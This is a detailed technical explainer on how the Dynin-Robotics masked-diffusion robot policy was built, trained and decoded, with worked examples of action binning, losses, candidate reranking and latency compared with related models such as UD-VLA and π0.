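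Training took three stages and about 63,000 hours of computation on NVIDIA H100 chips, added up over all the chips.

1. **New abilities.** The model learned to describe videos, transcribe speech and read text aloud. In the process it lost much of what MMaDA could do: its GSM8K score fell from 56.3% to 4.2%.
2. **Merging and joint training.** The team averaged the parameters of the original and the newly trained model in a 60:40 ratio. For the parts tied to particular tokens, they kept MMaDA's values for text and images and took the new values for speech. They then trained the merged model on all its tasks together, with some 34 million examples, including 1.1 million image edits.
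3. **Harder material.** The model practiced written reasoning, larger pictures and longer speech.

Merging recovered only some of the abilities the first stage had erased. Right after merging, the model scored 23.4% on GSM8K, and it scored 72.1 on a test of identifying which objects were in a picture, compared with MMaDA's 86.1. Most of the final performance therefore depended on the joint training that followed. Training such a model on robot recordings could also erase earlier abilities.

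The finished Dynin-Omni model scored far higher than MMaDA, but its results against specialist models of similar or larger size were mixed. The table uses MMaDA's published scores, including 73.4% on GSM8K, which is well above the 56.3% that Kim and colleagues measured when they ran MMaDA themselves.

| Test | MMaDA | Dynin-Omni | Best specialist listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-level math (GSM8K) | 73.4% | 87.6% | 89.8% |
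| Harder math (MATH) | 36.0% | 49.6% | 62.6% |
| College-level questions about images (MMMU) | 30.2% | 51.6% | 62.2% |
| Generating pictures to match a description (GenEval) | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Placing objects correctly in those pictures | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Editing pictures (ImgEdit) | not listed | 3.77 | 4.33 |

The result for placing objects is the most relevant to robots, because a goal image has to show, for example, an apple in a bowl rather than beside it. In editing, the model did better at replacing objects (4.23) and removing them (4.05) than at changing backgrounds (3.25) or making edits that involve an action (3.43). None of these tests involved a robot.

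The number of passes Dynin-Omni needs depends on the task. On GSM8K it did little better than chance with 128 passes, and Kim and colleagues used 1,024 for the score in the table. Image generation took only 16 passes, and editing worked well with 8 to 32. For a robot that has to replan several times a minute or more often, predicting an image is therefore much more practical than writing out a long chain of reasoning.

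Dynin-Omni can describe a video but can't generate one. Its later training stages used only five frames from each clip, and a trial with 20 frames brought no clear improvement. If Mimic-Video is right about the value of video training, Dynin-Omni lacked that advantage and had to learn most of its physics from robot recordings. It did start with strong language and still-image abilities in a single network.

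### Masked diffusion in earlier robot policies

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the method to actions alone in *Discrete Diffusion VLA*. They modified OpenVLA, which produces action tokens from left to right, so that it fills in a whole chunk over 12 passes. In their LIBERO tests, a chunk held eight actions of seven numbers each, or 56 tokens. Six of the numbers had 256 bins each, and the seventh set the gripper to open or closed. The loss left out the 1/t weight.

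The system can also mask a token again after keeping it. At each pass, it rechecks the kept tokens and masks any whose probability is below a threshold, which rises from pass to pass. In MDLM, by contrast, a revealed token stays unchanged.

Discrete Diffusion VLA averaged a 96.4% success rate on LIBERO in its best run, compared with 95.5% for a version of OpenVLA that predicts all the action tokens in one pass and 97.1% for one that outputs continuous numbers. The order in which the model filled in tokens made a small difference. On one group of LIBERO tasks, keeping the tokens predicted with the highest confidence first gave 96.8% and a random order gave 95.8%, a difference of five successes in 500 attempts.

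When the researchers reworded the instructions for the same group of tasks, the policy's success rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, while the one-pass version's fell by 8.0. Liang and colleagues attribute this to training the actions with the same kind of loss as the original language model, which they say preserves more of its knowledge. On a real robot, the policy rang a bell in 10 of 15 attempts, compared with 8 for π0, and the two tied at placing a cup on a coaster.

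Cutting the number of passes from 56 to 12 made the policy about twice as fast as OpenVLA, at 69 milliseconds per chunk instead of 136. OpenVLA's caching accounts for much of the difference between this speedup and the nearly fivefold reduction in passes. Without caching, OpenVLA took 210 milliseconds.

Being able to fill in actions in any order may matter less than it seems. *Fast-dVLA* (2026) found that Dream-VLA, another masked-diffusion policy, mostly settled the early actions in a chunk before the later ones, although its design didn't require this.

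Unlike Discrete Diffusion VLA, which predicts no images, UD-VLA predicts a future image along with a chunk of actions. The model, introduced in *Unified Diffusion VLA* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), places the tokens of both in one sequence and fills them in during the same passes. It can therefore revise the predicted actions as the image becomes clearer, whereas CoT-VLA finished its subgoal image before starting on the actions.

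Information flows in only one direction, however. Let v and a be the partly masked image and action tokens, v′ and a′ the same tokens after one more pass, and c the instruction and current image. Each pass then follows this formula:

p(v′, a′ | v, a, c) = p(v′ | v, c) · p(a′ | v, a, c)

In UD-VLA, the action tokens depend on the image tokens, but not the other way around. Chen and colleagues chose this so that rough early guesses about the movement couldn't distort the image. As a result, UD-VLA predicts what should happen next under the instruction, but it can't show what a particular movement would lead to. The predicted image would be the same for any two action chunks someone wanted to compare.

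The team first trained the network to predict future images, then trained it on images and actions together. They gave the image tokens less weight in the loss so that these wouldn't dominate it, and they too left out the 1/t factor. They report better results than any earlier method on several simulated benchmarks, including LIBERO, and generation four times as fast as left-to-right methods.

MMaDA-VLA followed in March 2026. Lee and colleagues describe it as another policy that fills in visual states and actions together and uses a predicted goal to guide its movements. Models before Dynin-Robotics had therefore already predicted images, used them to guide actions, and generated both by masked diffusion. The comparison below draws on the UD-VLA paper and on Lee and colleagues' survey of what each model's designers had reported.

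| Ability | Discrete Diffusion VLA | UD-VLA | MMaDA-VLA | Dynin-Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generates actions by masked diffusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts a future or goal image | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses that image to guide actions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts the next image for a given action chunk | No | No | No | Yes |
| Uses such predictions to choose between action chunks | No | No | No | Yes |
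| Works out the instruction from images of the task | No | No | No | Yes |

Dynin-Robotics uses a form of joint denoising in which the actions and the next frame can influence each other, unlike in UD-VLA. Cosmos Policy could already predict the results of actions and choose between them, but Lee and colleagues brought these abilities into a masked-diffusion model that had also learned language.

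## How Dynin-Robotics was built and trained

Dynin-Omni, the general-purpose model from Kim and colleagues, had no tokens for movements. To turn it into a robot policy, Lee and colleagues added action tokens to its vocabulary and trained it further in two stages, first on a broad mixture of robot recordings and then separately for each test setting. They did not change the network's design or its text and image tokenizers. The speech tokens are still in the vocabulary, but the robot training did not use them.

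### Turning movements into tokens

Each action consists of seven numbers, and the software turns each number into one token. It first rescales the number to between −1 and 1. If a is the original number and ℓ and u are the lower and upper limits of its usual range, the rescaled value is:

z = 2(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ) − 1

The software then divides the range from −1 to 1 into B equal bins, numbered from 0. The bin number b is this value, rounded down:

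b = ⌊B(z + 1)/2⌋

To turn a predicted bin back into a movement, the software takes the center of the bin and reverses the rescaling. The center is:

ẑ = 2(b + ½)/B − 1

Suppose the limits are 2 centimeters to the left and right, and a recorded action moves the gripper 6 millimeters to the right. The rescaled value is 0.30. With 32 bins, the formula gives 20.8, so the movement falls in bin 20 and comes back as 0.281, or 5.6 millimeters. With 256 bins, it falls in bin 166 and comes back as 0.301, or almost exactly 6 millimeters.

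In pretraining, the team set the limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles of each dataset, rather than at the most extreme values, which makes them robust to errors. If the upper limit were the maximum, a single faulty reading of 20 centimeters would stretch the range in this example from 4 to 22 centimeters and make every bin more than five times as wide. But the software also cuts off large movements that are real. With 32 bins, a movement of 3 centimeters would come back as 1.94 centimeters.

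Because the number of bins is even, no bin is centered on zero. With 32 bins, a value of exactly 0 falls in bin 16 and is decoded as 0.031. In the example, that is a sideways movement of 0.6 millimeters, which would add up to about 3 millimeters over a five-action chunk unless later actions corrected it.

Unlike the other six numbers, the gripper's number always gives how far open the gripper should be, rather than a change from its current opening.

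### The shared sequence

For each training example, the software arranges the tokens in one sequence:

1. a marker for the training task
2. the current camera image, or several frames from the recording
3. the instruction
4. the action chunk
5. the next camera image
6. the goal image
7. sensor readings
8. other text about the recording

Most examples leave out several of these parts. The action chunk lists all seven numbers of the first action, then all seven of the second, and so on.

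The actions come before the goal image in this sequence, but a visible goal image can still influence them because the network doesn't work from left to right.

Lee and colleagues left the place for sensor readings empty, both when training the released checkpoint and in all their post-trained policies. The AIDAS Lab website nevertheless advertises "sensor integrated action generation", and the software can bin readings of force, touch or the arm's own position in the same way as actions.

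The reported policies therefore work from camera images and text alone. If the gripper blocks the camera's view of the apple, they have no grip-force reading to show whether the fingers are holding it. Cosmos Policy and Mimic-Video, by contrast, receive the robot's current position as an input.

### Four training tasks

The same recording can provide examples for four tasks, depending on which tokens the software hides. The table shows this for a recording of an arm carrying out "put the apple in the bowl".

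| Training task | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The current image, with the gripper above the apple; the instruction; in some examples, the goal image | The action chunk that lowers the gripper |
| Next-frame prediction | The current image, the instruction and the action chunk | The next camera image, with the gripper slightly lower |
| Goal-image prediction | The first image, with the apple on the table, and the instruction | The final image, with the apple in the bowl |
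| Describing a trajectory in words | A selection of images from the recording | "Put the apple in the bowl" |

When the network predicts the next frame, the result should look almost the same as the current one, and the visible actions determine most of the changes. But the goal image may look very different from the first image, and the network has to predict it without any record of the movements in between.

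When the network describes a trajectory, it goes from images to words, the reverse of the usual direction. To produce the right instruction, it has to identify which object moved and where it went. This may strengthen the link between instructions and changes in the scene, a link the policy also needs.

The team pretrained the released checkpoint only on robot recordings. Predicting a goal image and describing a trajectory don't require a record of the robot's commands, so ordinary videos of people moving objects could have provided more examples, as they did for CoT-VLA.

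As in any masked-diffusion training, the software usually hides only part of the target. It hides text and image tokens at random positions, but for actions it hides a continuous block, such as all the numbers of two consecutive actions. This matches how the trained model generates actions, block by block. Hiding a block probably also makes the missing numbers harder to predict, because consecutive movements tend to be similar and the network could often fill in a single missing number from its neighbors.

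The network can predict only tokens of the right kind, so it can't output a word where an action belongs. Its loss is the masked-diffusion loss explained earlier, including the 1/t factor, divided by the number of tokens in the target. Without this division, an image of several hundred tokens would count far more than a chunk of 35 action tokens.

### Near misses and large errors

The masked-diffusion loss treats bins as unrelated categories, like words. If the correct bin is 166, the loss penalizes the network equally for favoring bin 167 or bin 3, though the first error would hardly affect the arm and the second could send it the wrong way.

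For the policy task in pretraining, Lee and colleagues therefore added a second loss that depends on distance. This loss is the absolute difference between the recorded value and the network's average prediction. The average is the sum of the bin centers, each multiplied by the probability the network gives that bin.

Suppose that the correct value is 0.30, in bin 166 of 256, and the network gives this bin a probability of 0.6. The masked-diffusion loss is 0.51, whichever bins get the remaining 0.4. If it all goes to bin 176, ten bins away, the average prediction is 0.33 and the second loss is 0.03. If it all goes to bin 38, which represents movement in the opposite direction, the average is −0.10 and the second loss is 0.40. The team multiplied the second loss by 0.2 before adding it to the first.

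### How often a task appears and how much it counts

At each training step, a fixed schedule lists the tasks to practice, and the policy task may appear more than once. The software computes the loss for each entry on the list, multiplies it by that task's weight and takes the average:

L = (1/n) · Σ λ_o · L_o

Here n is the number of entries, L_o is the loss for an entry with task o, and λ_o is that task's weight.

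The loss weights are 1 for the policy task, 0.2 for next-frame prediction, 0.05 for describing a trajectory and 0.2 for goal-image prediction. If a schedule lists the policy task twice and each of the others once, and every entry has the same loss before weighting, the policy task makes up 40% of the entries but 82% of the total weighted loss.

Sampling a task twice as often at half the weight would leave its average influence on the loss unchanged, but the network would train on twice as many examples of that task, which would take more computation. A low weight lets the team include a task regularly while limiting how much it changes the parameters that the policy also uses.

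### Pretraining on 48 datasets

Lee and colleagues took the pretraining recordings from 48 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a collection that pools data from many different robots. These datasets contain 1,332,985 trajectories, each a recording of a single attempt at a task. The trajectories contain 65,217,081 transitions, or steps from one camera image to the next, for an average of about 49 per trajectory.

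A long trajectory provides many examples of actions but only one final image and usually one instruction. The team therefore sampled each dataset in proportion to its number of transitions for the policy and next-frame tasks, and in proportion to its number of trajectories for the other two tasks. They could also adjust each dataset's share with an additional weight.

For example, suppose one dataset has 1,000 trajectories of 200 steps and another has 4,000 trajectories of 25 steps. With equal dataset weights, the first would provide two-thirds of the action examples, and the second four-fifths of the goal images.

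To spread the work over 32 parallel processes, the team split the larger datasets, making 99 parts in all, and sorted the parts into eight groups of similar size. Each process switched groups every round, so after eight rounds it had worked with data from all eight.

Pretraining had two segments:

| | First segment | Second segment |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the network | 21,800 | 5,800 |
| Weight of the policy loss | Equal to the others | 1 |
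| Weight of next-frame prediction | Equal to the others | 0.2 |
| Weight of describing a trajectory | Equal to the others | 0.05 |
| Weight of goal-image prediction | Equal to the others | 0.2 |

In the second segment, the team also scheduled the policy task more often. Training therefore began with equal loss weights for all four tasks and then focused on producing actions.

The second segment started from the parameters at the end of the first but reset the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to change each parameter. In both segments, the size of the changes rose gradually over the first 4,000 updates and then declined. This warm-up took up more than two-thirds of the second segment, leaving only 1,800 updates.

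The two segments total 27,600 updates. The software processed eight small batches of examples before each update, or 220,800 batches in all, which is why the released checkpoint has "220k" in its name.

RT-2's builders mixed ordinary web examples into its training data, but Lee and colleagues used only robot recordings, in which the only text to predict was a short instruction. This may have erased some of Dynin-Omni's general knowledge, much as the first stage of Dynin-Omni's training had erased some of MMaDA's. A policy may not need to solve math problems, but it needs general knowledge to interpret indirect instructions. The Dynin-Robotics paper reports no tests of general knowledge after this training.

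### What seven numbers leave out

The robots in the 48 datasets include single arms, arms on mobile bases, wheeled robots and a two-armed robot. They have different numbers of joints and take commands in different forms. Before mixing the recordings, the team converted all the commands to the seven numbers that Dynin-Robotics uses. If a robot did not use one of the six movement numbers, the software set that number to zero.

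This lets the network learn from very different robots. A six-joint arm and a seven-joint arm have to turn their joints differently to lower a gripper onto an apple, but the seven numbers can be the same.

The conversion also discards information. Seven numbers can't represent the movements of two grippers, individual fingers, or a base that drives while its arm reaches for something. They also omit the position of the elbow. An arm with seven joints can often hold its gripper in the same place with its elbow high or low, but the network can't choose the higher position to avoid a cup.

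The team reduced each action in the two-armed recordings to the same seven numbers. The camera images can still show both arms moving, so when the network predicts the next frame, it may have to predict movement that the actions it is given don't explain. The released model outputs only seven numbers per action, so controlling two arms would require extending the action format and retraining the model.

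Even after the conversion, the same token can stand for different distances because each dataset has its own limits. If the limits are 2 centimeters in each direction, a value of 0.30 means 6 millimeters, but if they are 5 millimeters, it means 1.5 millimeters. The robots also receive commands at different rates. Moving 1 centimeter per action means 5 centimeters per second at five actions per second, and 15 centimeters per second at fifteen. In pretraining, the network has to infer the right scale from the rest of the input, such as the look of the robot and its surroundings.

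### Post-training for each test setting

Post-training removes much of this ambiguity because each version of the model learns from a single setting. The team made separate versions for LIBERO, the Franka arm and VLABench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They used two of the VLABench tasks, selecting a fruit and inserting a flower. For each setting, they recalculated the movement limits, adapted the software to the available cameras and chose the number of bins.

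Changing the number of bins also changes what the action tokens mean, because the software reuses the same tokens, starting from the first. With the 256 bins used in pretraining, the token for bin 20 stands for −0.840, a large movement in one direction. With the 32 bins the team chose for VLABench, the same token stands for 0.281, a moderate movement in the opposite direction. The network has to relearn these meanings in post-training, but it can keep what it learned about objects, scenes and the general course of a task.

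Post-training uses the same weighted average loss as before, normally without the extra loss for distance. For VLABench, 65% of the scheduled examples were for the policy task, 20% for next-frame prediction, 5% for describing a trajectory and 10% for goal-image prediction, all with a loss weight of 1. Training lasted 70,000 steps. The section on simulated tests covers experiments that varied the bins, tasks and pretraining.

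Lee and colleagues say that a post-training run may use all four tasks or only the policy task. They report the task shares and loss weights for VLABench but not for the Franka arm, so it is unclear whether the version that scored 78.4% was still trained on image prediction during post-training or only on producing actions. The missing details also make the result harder to reproduce from the released checkpoint.

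### Smoothness, length and success in the prompt

In some post-training runs, the team labeled the instruction for the policy task with how smooth the recorded movement was, how many steps the whole demonstration took, and whether it succeeded. Such labels can let a network learn from demonstrations of varying quality. The user can then request behavior like that in the better demonstrations by putting their labels in the prompt.

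The measure of smoothness is based on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For each five-action chunk, the software works out the arm's successive positions y₀ to y₄ from the six rescaled movement numbers, leaving out the gripper. It then calculates:

j_h = (y_h − 3y_{h−1} + 3y_{h−2} − y_{h−3}) / Δt³

Here Δt is the time between actions. Each calculation needs four positions, so five positions give two results, j₃ and j₄. The software averages their sizes.

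If the arm moves in only one direction, by 0.1 on the rescaled range in each of the five actions, its positions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and both results are zero because the speed is constant. If the last movement is 0.2 instead, the final position is 0.6, and the top of the fraction is 0 for j₃ and 0.1 for j₄. The simulated tests run at 20 actions per second, so Δt³ is 0.000125, j₄ is 800 and the average is 400.

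The smoothness value is calculated from the same five actions that the network has to predict, so during training it reveals some information about them. When the robot is working, there are no recorded actions to measure, so the prompt contains fixed values, by default 300 for jerk and 200 for the number of steps, along with the desired success value.

The default jerk value describes different movements in different settings. At the Franka arm's 15 actions per second, the uneven movement in the example would score 169 instead of 400, so a prompt value of 300 describes a rougher movement on the real arm than in simulation, at least on the rescaled range.

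The success label is unlikely to help because every demonstration in the training data succeeded, so the label was always "true". Including failed attempts, as Cosmos Policy's builders did, might make the label useful. Lee and colleagues don't compare results with and without the three labels.

### A controller that decides which tokens to redo

Imitating demonstrations trains the network to restore recorded actions, but doesn't directly reward it for completing the task or for doing so in few passes. The team therefore designed a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a task repeatedly and learns from the rewards it receives.

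This stage leaves the main network's parameters unchanged. It trains a small additional network, the remasking controller, that selects which of the main network's predictions to keep. Another network, which estimates future rewards, helps train the controller.

A chunk of 35 action tokens might go through the process like this:

1. The main network guesses all 35 tokens.
2. The controller decides to redo eight of them and chooses which eight. The software masks these again and keeps the other 27.
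3. The main network guesses the eight masked tokens again, now with the 27 kept tokens as additional input.
4. The controller decides to redo none, and the chunk is complete after two passes.

For each guess, the controller receives the main network's internal features at that position and three measures of certainty: the highest probability, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and how widely the probability is spread over the bins. It also receives the current pass number.

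The controller first chooses how many tokens to redo and then which ones, because 35 tokens have over 34 billion possible subsets. It has to accept at least one new token in each pass, so the process ends after at most 35 passes. Unlike Discrete Diffusion VLA, it can't reopen a token it accepted in an earlier pass.

During training, the controller tries to maximize the expected value of:

J = Σ_t γ^t · (r_t − η_den · K_t − η_step)

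In this formula, r_t is the reward from the task at step t and K_t is the number of passes the network used. The two η values are penalties, one applied for each pass and the other for each step of the task. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards and penalties.

Suppose that success earns a reward of 1, each pass carries a penalty of 0.001 and an attempt takes 30 chunks. Using two passes per chunk instead of five saves 90 passes, which reduces the total penalty by 0.09. Ignoring the discount and the per-step penalty, the faster method is better if it lowers the chance of success by less than 9 percentage points. The penalties therefore determine how much accuracy the controller trades for speed.

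Lee and colleagues did not measure the controller's effect separately from their other post-training and generation choices. Their speed tests use a simpler rule, which keeps the tokens the network predicts with high confidence, so the speed gains in those tests do not come from the controller.

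## How the model turns a predicted picture into movement

Dynin-Robotics learned to predict actions, next frames and goal images as separate tasks. While controlling the robot, the software can combine these predictions in six ways without retraining the network. In each, the network receives the current camera image and the instruction, and the arm carries out a short sequence of actions (an action chunk).

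| Mode | Extra input for the actions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Action-only decoding | None | An action chunk |
| Joint denoising | None | An action chunk and the next frame, filled in together |
| Goal-guided decoding (default) | A goal image, generated first | An action chunk |
| Candidate reranking | None | The original chunk or a slightly different one, chosen with the help of a predicted next frame |
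| Goal-guided joint denoising | A goal image, generated first | An action chunk and the next frame, filled in together |
| Goal-guided reranking | A goal image, generated first | The original chunk or a slightly different one, chosen with the help of the goal image |

Lee and colleagues used the default mode for their results on LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark, although the last two modes in the table had higher success rates on VLABench.

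### The default mode, step by step

For the instruction "put the apple in the bowl", goal-guided decoding works like this:

1. The tokenizers convert the first camera image and the instruction into tokens.
2. The software adds the marker for goal-image prediction and a grid of masked image tokens.
3. The network fills in the grid over several passes. It might settle the bare table early and need more passes for the inside of the bowl, where the apple could come to rest in several places.
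4. The software builds a second sequence from the policy marker, the current camera image, the instruction, the finished goal image and 35 masked action tokens.
5. The network fills in the action tokens. While the gripper is still far from the apple, they should move it forward and down with its fingers open.
6. The software converts the tokens to movements, and the arm carries out the five actions.
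7. The camera takes a new image, which replaces the current image in step 4, and the network generates the next chunk.

The first three steps happen once and the others repeat until the attempt ends, so the goal image depends only on the scene at the start. If someone pushes the bowl aside halfway through, the current image shows it in its new place but the goal image still shows it in the old one, and the network has to choose actions from two pictures that don't match. SuSIE and CoT-VLA, the earlier systems that generated subgoal images, made a new one in every cycle, which took more time but kept the picture up to date.

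The network uses the same goal image during the approach, the grip and the move to the bowl. That image shows only the finished task, so the network has to infer the next stage from the current image.

### Filling in actions and the next frame together

In the default mode, the goal image is complete before the network starts predicting actions. In joint denoising, the software puts 35 masked action tokens and a masked next frame in the same sequence, and the network predicts both in every pass. The software allows only action tokens in the action positions and only image tokens in the image positions.

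Suppose the gripper is to the right of the apple. After the first pass, the network may give a high probability to moving the gripper left but not to any particular distance. Once the software has kept some of the action tokens, patches that show the gripper further left become more probable. As the software keeps some of those patches too, the network uses them to predict the remaining action tokens. Only the actions are needed to move the arm.

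In joint denoising, the network receives a sequence in which the next frame and the action chunk are both incomplete, labeled with the markers of both tasks. It was not trained on such sequences. It learned to predict actions without a next frame in the sequence, and to predict next frames with the action chunk fully visible. UD-VLA, by contrast, was trained on images and actions together.

Goal-guided joint denoising adds a finished goal image, which shows the end of the task. The image stays visible in every pass while the network predicts the next fraction of a second.

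### Choosing between action chunks

Candidate reranking starts from a complete action chunk, which the network generates with or without a goal image. The software then varies this chunk by replacing low-confidence tokens with other bins to which the network assigned relatively high probability. One candidate might move the gripper slightly further left than the original, but the software does not look for entirely different plans, such as going around the other side of a cup.

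To compare the candidates, the software needs a reference image, y, which stays the same for all of them. In goal-guided reranking, this is the goal image. Otherwise it is the next frame that the network predicts for the original chunk. The network then calculates how probable the reference image would be as the next frame after each candidate c:

E_image(c) = −(1/N) · Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | current image, instruction, c)

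Here N is the number of tokens in the reference image and yⱼ is the token at position j. A low value means the network predicts that the candidate is likely to produce the reference image. The software can score many candidates in one batch, without having the network generate a new picture for each.

A second score penalizes actions that the policy considered unlikely:

E_policy(c) = −(1/35) · Σᵢ log πᵢ(cᵢ)

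In this formula, πᵢ(cᵢ) is the probability the network gave to the candidate's bin at position i while it was generating the original chunk. The software saves these probabilities, so it doesn't have to calculate them again. The total is:

J(c) = E_image(c) + α · E_policy(c)

The weight α sets how strongly the policy's opinion counts. The software picks the candidate with the lowest total, c\*, but replaces the original chunk, c⁰, only if both of these conditions hold:

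- E_image(c⁰) − E_image(c\*) ≥ δ, so the image score improves by at least a margin δ.
- J(c⁰) − J(c\*) > 0, so the total improves too.

Otherwise the arm carries out the original.

This example uses invented numbers and a reference image of only four tokens. After the original chunk, the network gives those tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 0.92, which average 0.48. After candidate A, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and the average negative logarithm falls to 0.34. The table adds two more candidates and invented policy scores, with α set to 0.5.

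| Chunk | Image score | Policy score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Candidate A | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Candidate B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Candidate C | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

Candidate A has the lowest total. If the margin δ is 0.05, the software replaces the original with A, because A's image score is better by 0.14. Candidate B has the best image score, but the policy gave its actions such a low probability that its total is worse than the original's. Without A, candidate C would have the lowest total, slightly better than the original's, but the software would keep the original because C improves the image score by only 0.03, which is less than the margin.

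Without a goal image, reranking instead uses the network's own prediction for the original chunk as the reference for the image score. A candidate can therefore outscore the original only by making that predicted outcome more probable, and the score doesn't measure whether the outcome is good for the task. Cosmos Policy, by contrast, estimates how well the task will turn out after each candidate.

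When the reference is a goal image, it shows success, but the score treats it as the next frame even though it may be ten seconds away. At the start, the apple is still on the table whichever candidate action the arm carries out, so the patches inside the bowl do little to separate the candidates. The patches around the gripper may matter more, but if the goal image shows the gripper above the bowl, a candidate that moves toward the bowl could wrongly score better than one that moves toward the apple. The policy score, the margin, and keeping the candidates close to the original all limit this risk.

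In the paper's notation, the next frame also comes only one time step after the current image, while the chunk covers five. If that notation is literal, the frame can show the effect of only the first action. A change to the fifth action could then affect the score only through patterns in the training recordings.

### Fewer passes and less work per pass

All six modes need repeated passes through a network with about 8 billion parameters. By contrast, π0 runs its large network once to process three camera images and the instruction, then runs a much smaller action expert ten times. *π0* reports that the first step takes 46 milliseconds and the ten runs take 27 milliseconds in total.

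Dynin-Robotics has no separate network for generating actions, so its speed depends mainly on the number of passes through the model. In each pass, the model predicts all the masked action tokens at once, but the base decoder keeps only one. It therefore needs 35 passes to produce a chunk of actions, no fewer than if it generated the tokens one at a time from left to right.

Block decoding keeps several tokens per pass. It divides the chunk into consecutive blocks and completes each one before starting the next. In each pass, it keeps every prediction in the current block whose confidence exceeds a threshold, which the team set at 0.9 for its accuracy tests. A block of seven tokens covers one action, and a block of 35 covers the whole chunk.

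For example, if the gripper is directly above the apple, the network may assign very high probabilities to the tokens for no sideways movement, no rotation and an open gripper, but a lower probability to any particular distance for moving down. The software could then keep those six tokens after the first pass and the token for downward movement after the second.

Keeping several tokens at once carries the risk described earlier for text. If half the demonstrators went past a cup on the left and half on the right, the first action in a chunk might go left and the second right. The threshold offers some protection. If the network gives left and right equal probability, neither reaches 0.9, so the software keeps neither until other tokens make one likely enough.

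The fast versions of Dynin-Robotics use dInfer, open-source software for running masked-diffusion language models (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025). dInfer decodes in blocks and reuses earlier computation. The reused results are only approximate because each newly kept token can affect the calculation at every other position.

The approximation works because much of the input hardly changes. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the results for the prompt stay almost constant while a model generates its answer. In Dynin-Robotics, the camera image, instruction and goal image serve as the prompt. The speed tests used a context of 2,048 tokens and a chunk of 35, so most of the sequence was fixed.

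*NPU Design for Diffusion Language Model Inference* (2026) describes two forms of reuse in an earlier system, Fast-dLLM. Both start with a full pass and store the results. One then recalculates the current block and everything after it, while the other recalculates only the current block, which is faster but less exact. The dInfer software also recalculates the tokens next to the current block and updates the whole sequence whenever a block is complete.

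In tests on text, Ma and colleagues found that reuse raised the speed of a diffusion language model from 407 to 681 tokens per second, while its average score fell from 54.3 to 54.0. Two further techniques save time without changing the method. The software combines many small operations on the graphics chip into fewer large ones, and it lines up the work for the next pass in advance so the chip doesn't sit idle.

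### Results on one chip

Lee and colleagues used a single NVIDIA B200, a data-center chip, to measure the effect. They also ran each decoder on LIBERO-Goal, one of the four groups of LIBERO tasks. In the table, the time per pass is the time per chunk divided by the number of passes.

| Decoder | Passes per chunk | Time per chunk | Time per pass | LIBERO-Goal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.00 | 3,796 ms | 108 ms | 97.8% ± 0.4 |
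| Seven-token blocks | 5.14 | 384 ms | 75 ms | 97.7% ± 0.2 |
| 35-token blocks | 1.73 | 130 ms | 75 ms | 97.2% ± 0.4 |

The largest speedup is about 29-fold, mostly from needing fewer passes. With 35-token blocks, the number of passes falls by a factor of 20, while each pass becomes only 1.4 times as fast. Five seven-token blocks need at least five passes, and the measured average was 5.14, so the network nearly always completed an action in one pass. If the software refreshes the whole sequence for every block, as dInfer does for text, it has few passes left in which to reuse anything.

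The faster decoders lost little accuracy. On recorded action chunks kept out of training, the base decoder chose the wrong bin for 0.25% of tokens, or about one token in every 12 chunks. The 35-token version did so for 0.54%, or about one token in every five chunks. The average error in the movements barely changed, which suggests that most wrong bins were close to the right ones. Success fell by 0.6 percentage points with 35-token blocks, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.4.

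These times don't include generating the goal image. At 75 milliseconds per pass, the 16 passes Dynin-Omni needed for a picture would take 1.2 seconds, but this is only a rough estimate because the sequence is different. In the default mode, this delay occurs once, before the arm starts to move.

The team also timed the six modes and reported their speeds in action numbers per second. Each action has seven numbers, and the table converts the speeds into the time for a five-action chunk.

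| Mode | Action numbers per second | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Action-only decoding | 9.24 | 3.79 s |
| Joint denoising | 8.81 | 3.98 s |
| Goal-guided decoding | 9.21 | 3.80 s |
| Candidate reranking | 4.90 | 7.14 s |
| Goal-guided joint denoising | 8.71 | 4.02 s |
| Goal-guided reranking | 4.83 | 7.25 s |

Goal guidance appears to add almost no time because the timings exclude generating the goal image and include only the slight delay from a longer input. Reranking nearly doubles the time. Most of the increase must come from making and scoring the candidates, since goal-guided reranking already has its reference image and is no faster than reranking without goal guidance.

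Joint denoising adds only about 5% to the running time, but this may not hold for the fast decoders. The action-only speed in this table matches the base decoder's, which suggests that the team timed all six modes without block decoding. When the network takes 35 passes for the actions, it can use the same passes to fill in the next frame. A fast decoder that averages 1.73 passes would have to produce hundreds of image tokens in about two passes or take extra passes for the picture. The 130-millisecond result therefore doesn't show how fast goal-guided joint denoising could be.

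### Why 130 milliseconds is not a 26-millisecond reaction time

The computer takes 130 milliseconds to produce five actions, an average of 26 milliseconds per action. Lee and colleagues report this average, which assumes the arm carries out all five actions before replanning. It does not measure how quickly the robot responds to a change.

Suppose the apple starts to roll just after the camera has taken an image. If the arm waits for each chunk before moving, this happens:

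1. The network takes 130 milliseconds to finish a chunk based on the old image.
2. The arm spends 333 milliseconds carrying it out, moving toward the apple's old position.
3. The camera takes a new image, and the network needs another 130 milliseconds to generate a chunk from it.

The first corrected movement comes almost 0.6 seconds after the apple begins to roll. Even if the apple rolls just before the camera takes an image, the delay is 130 milliseconds. Replanning after every action would shorten the longest delay to about a third of a second. But each action would then take 130 milliseconds of computing and 67 milliseconds of movement, so the arm would perform about five actions per second instead of 15.

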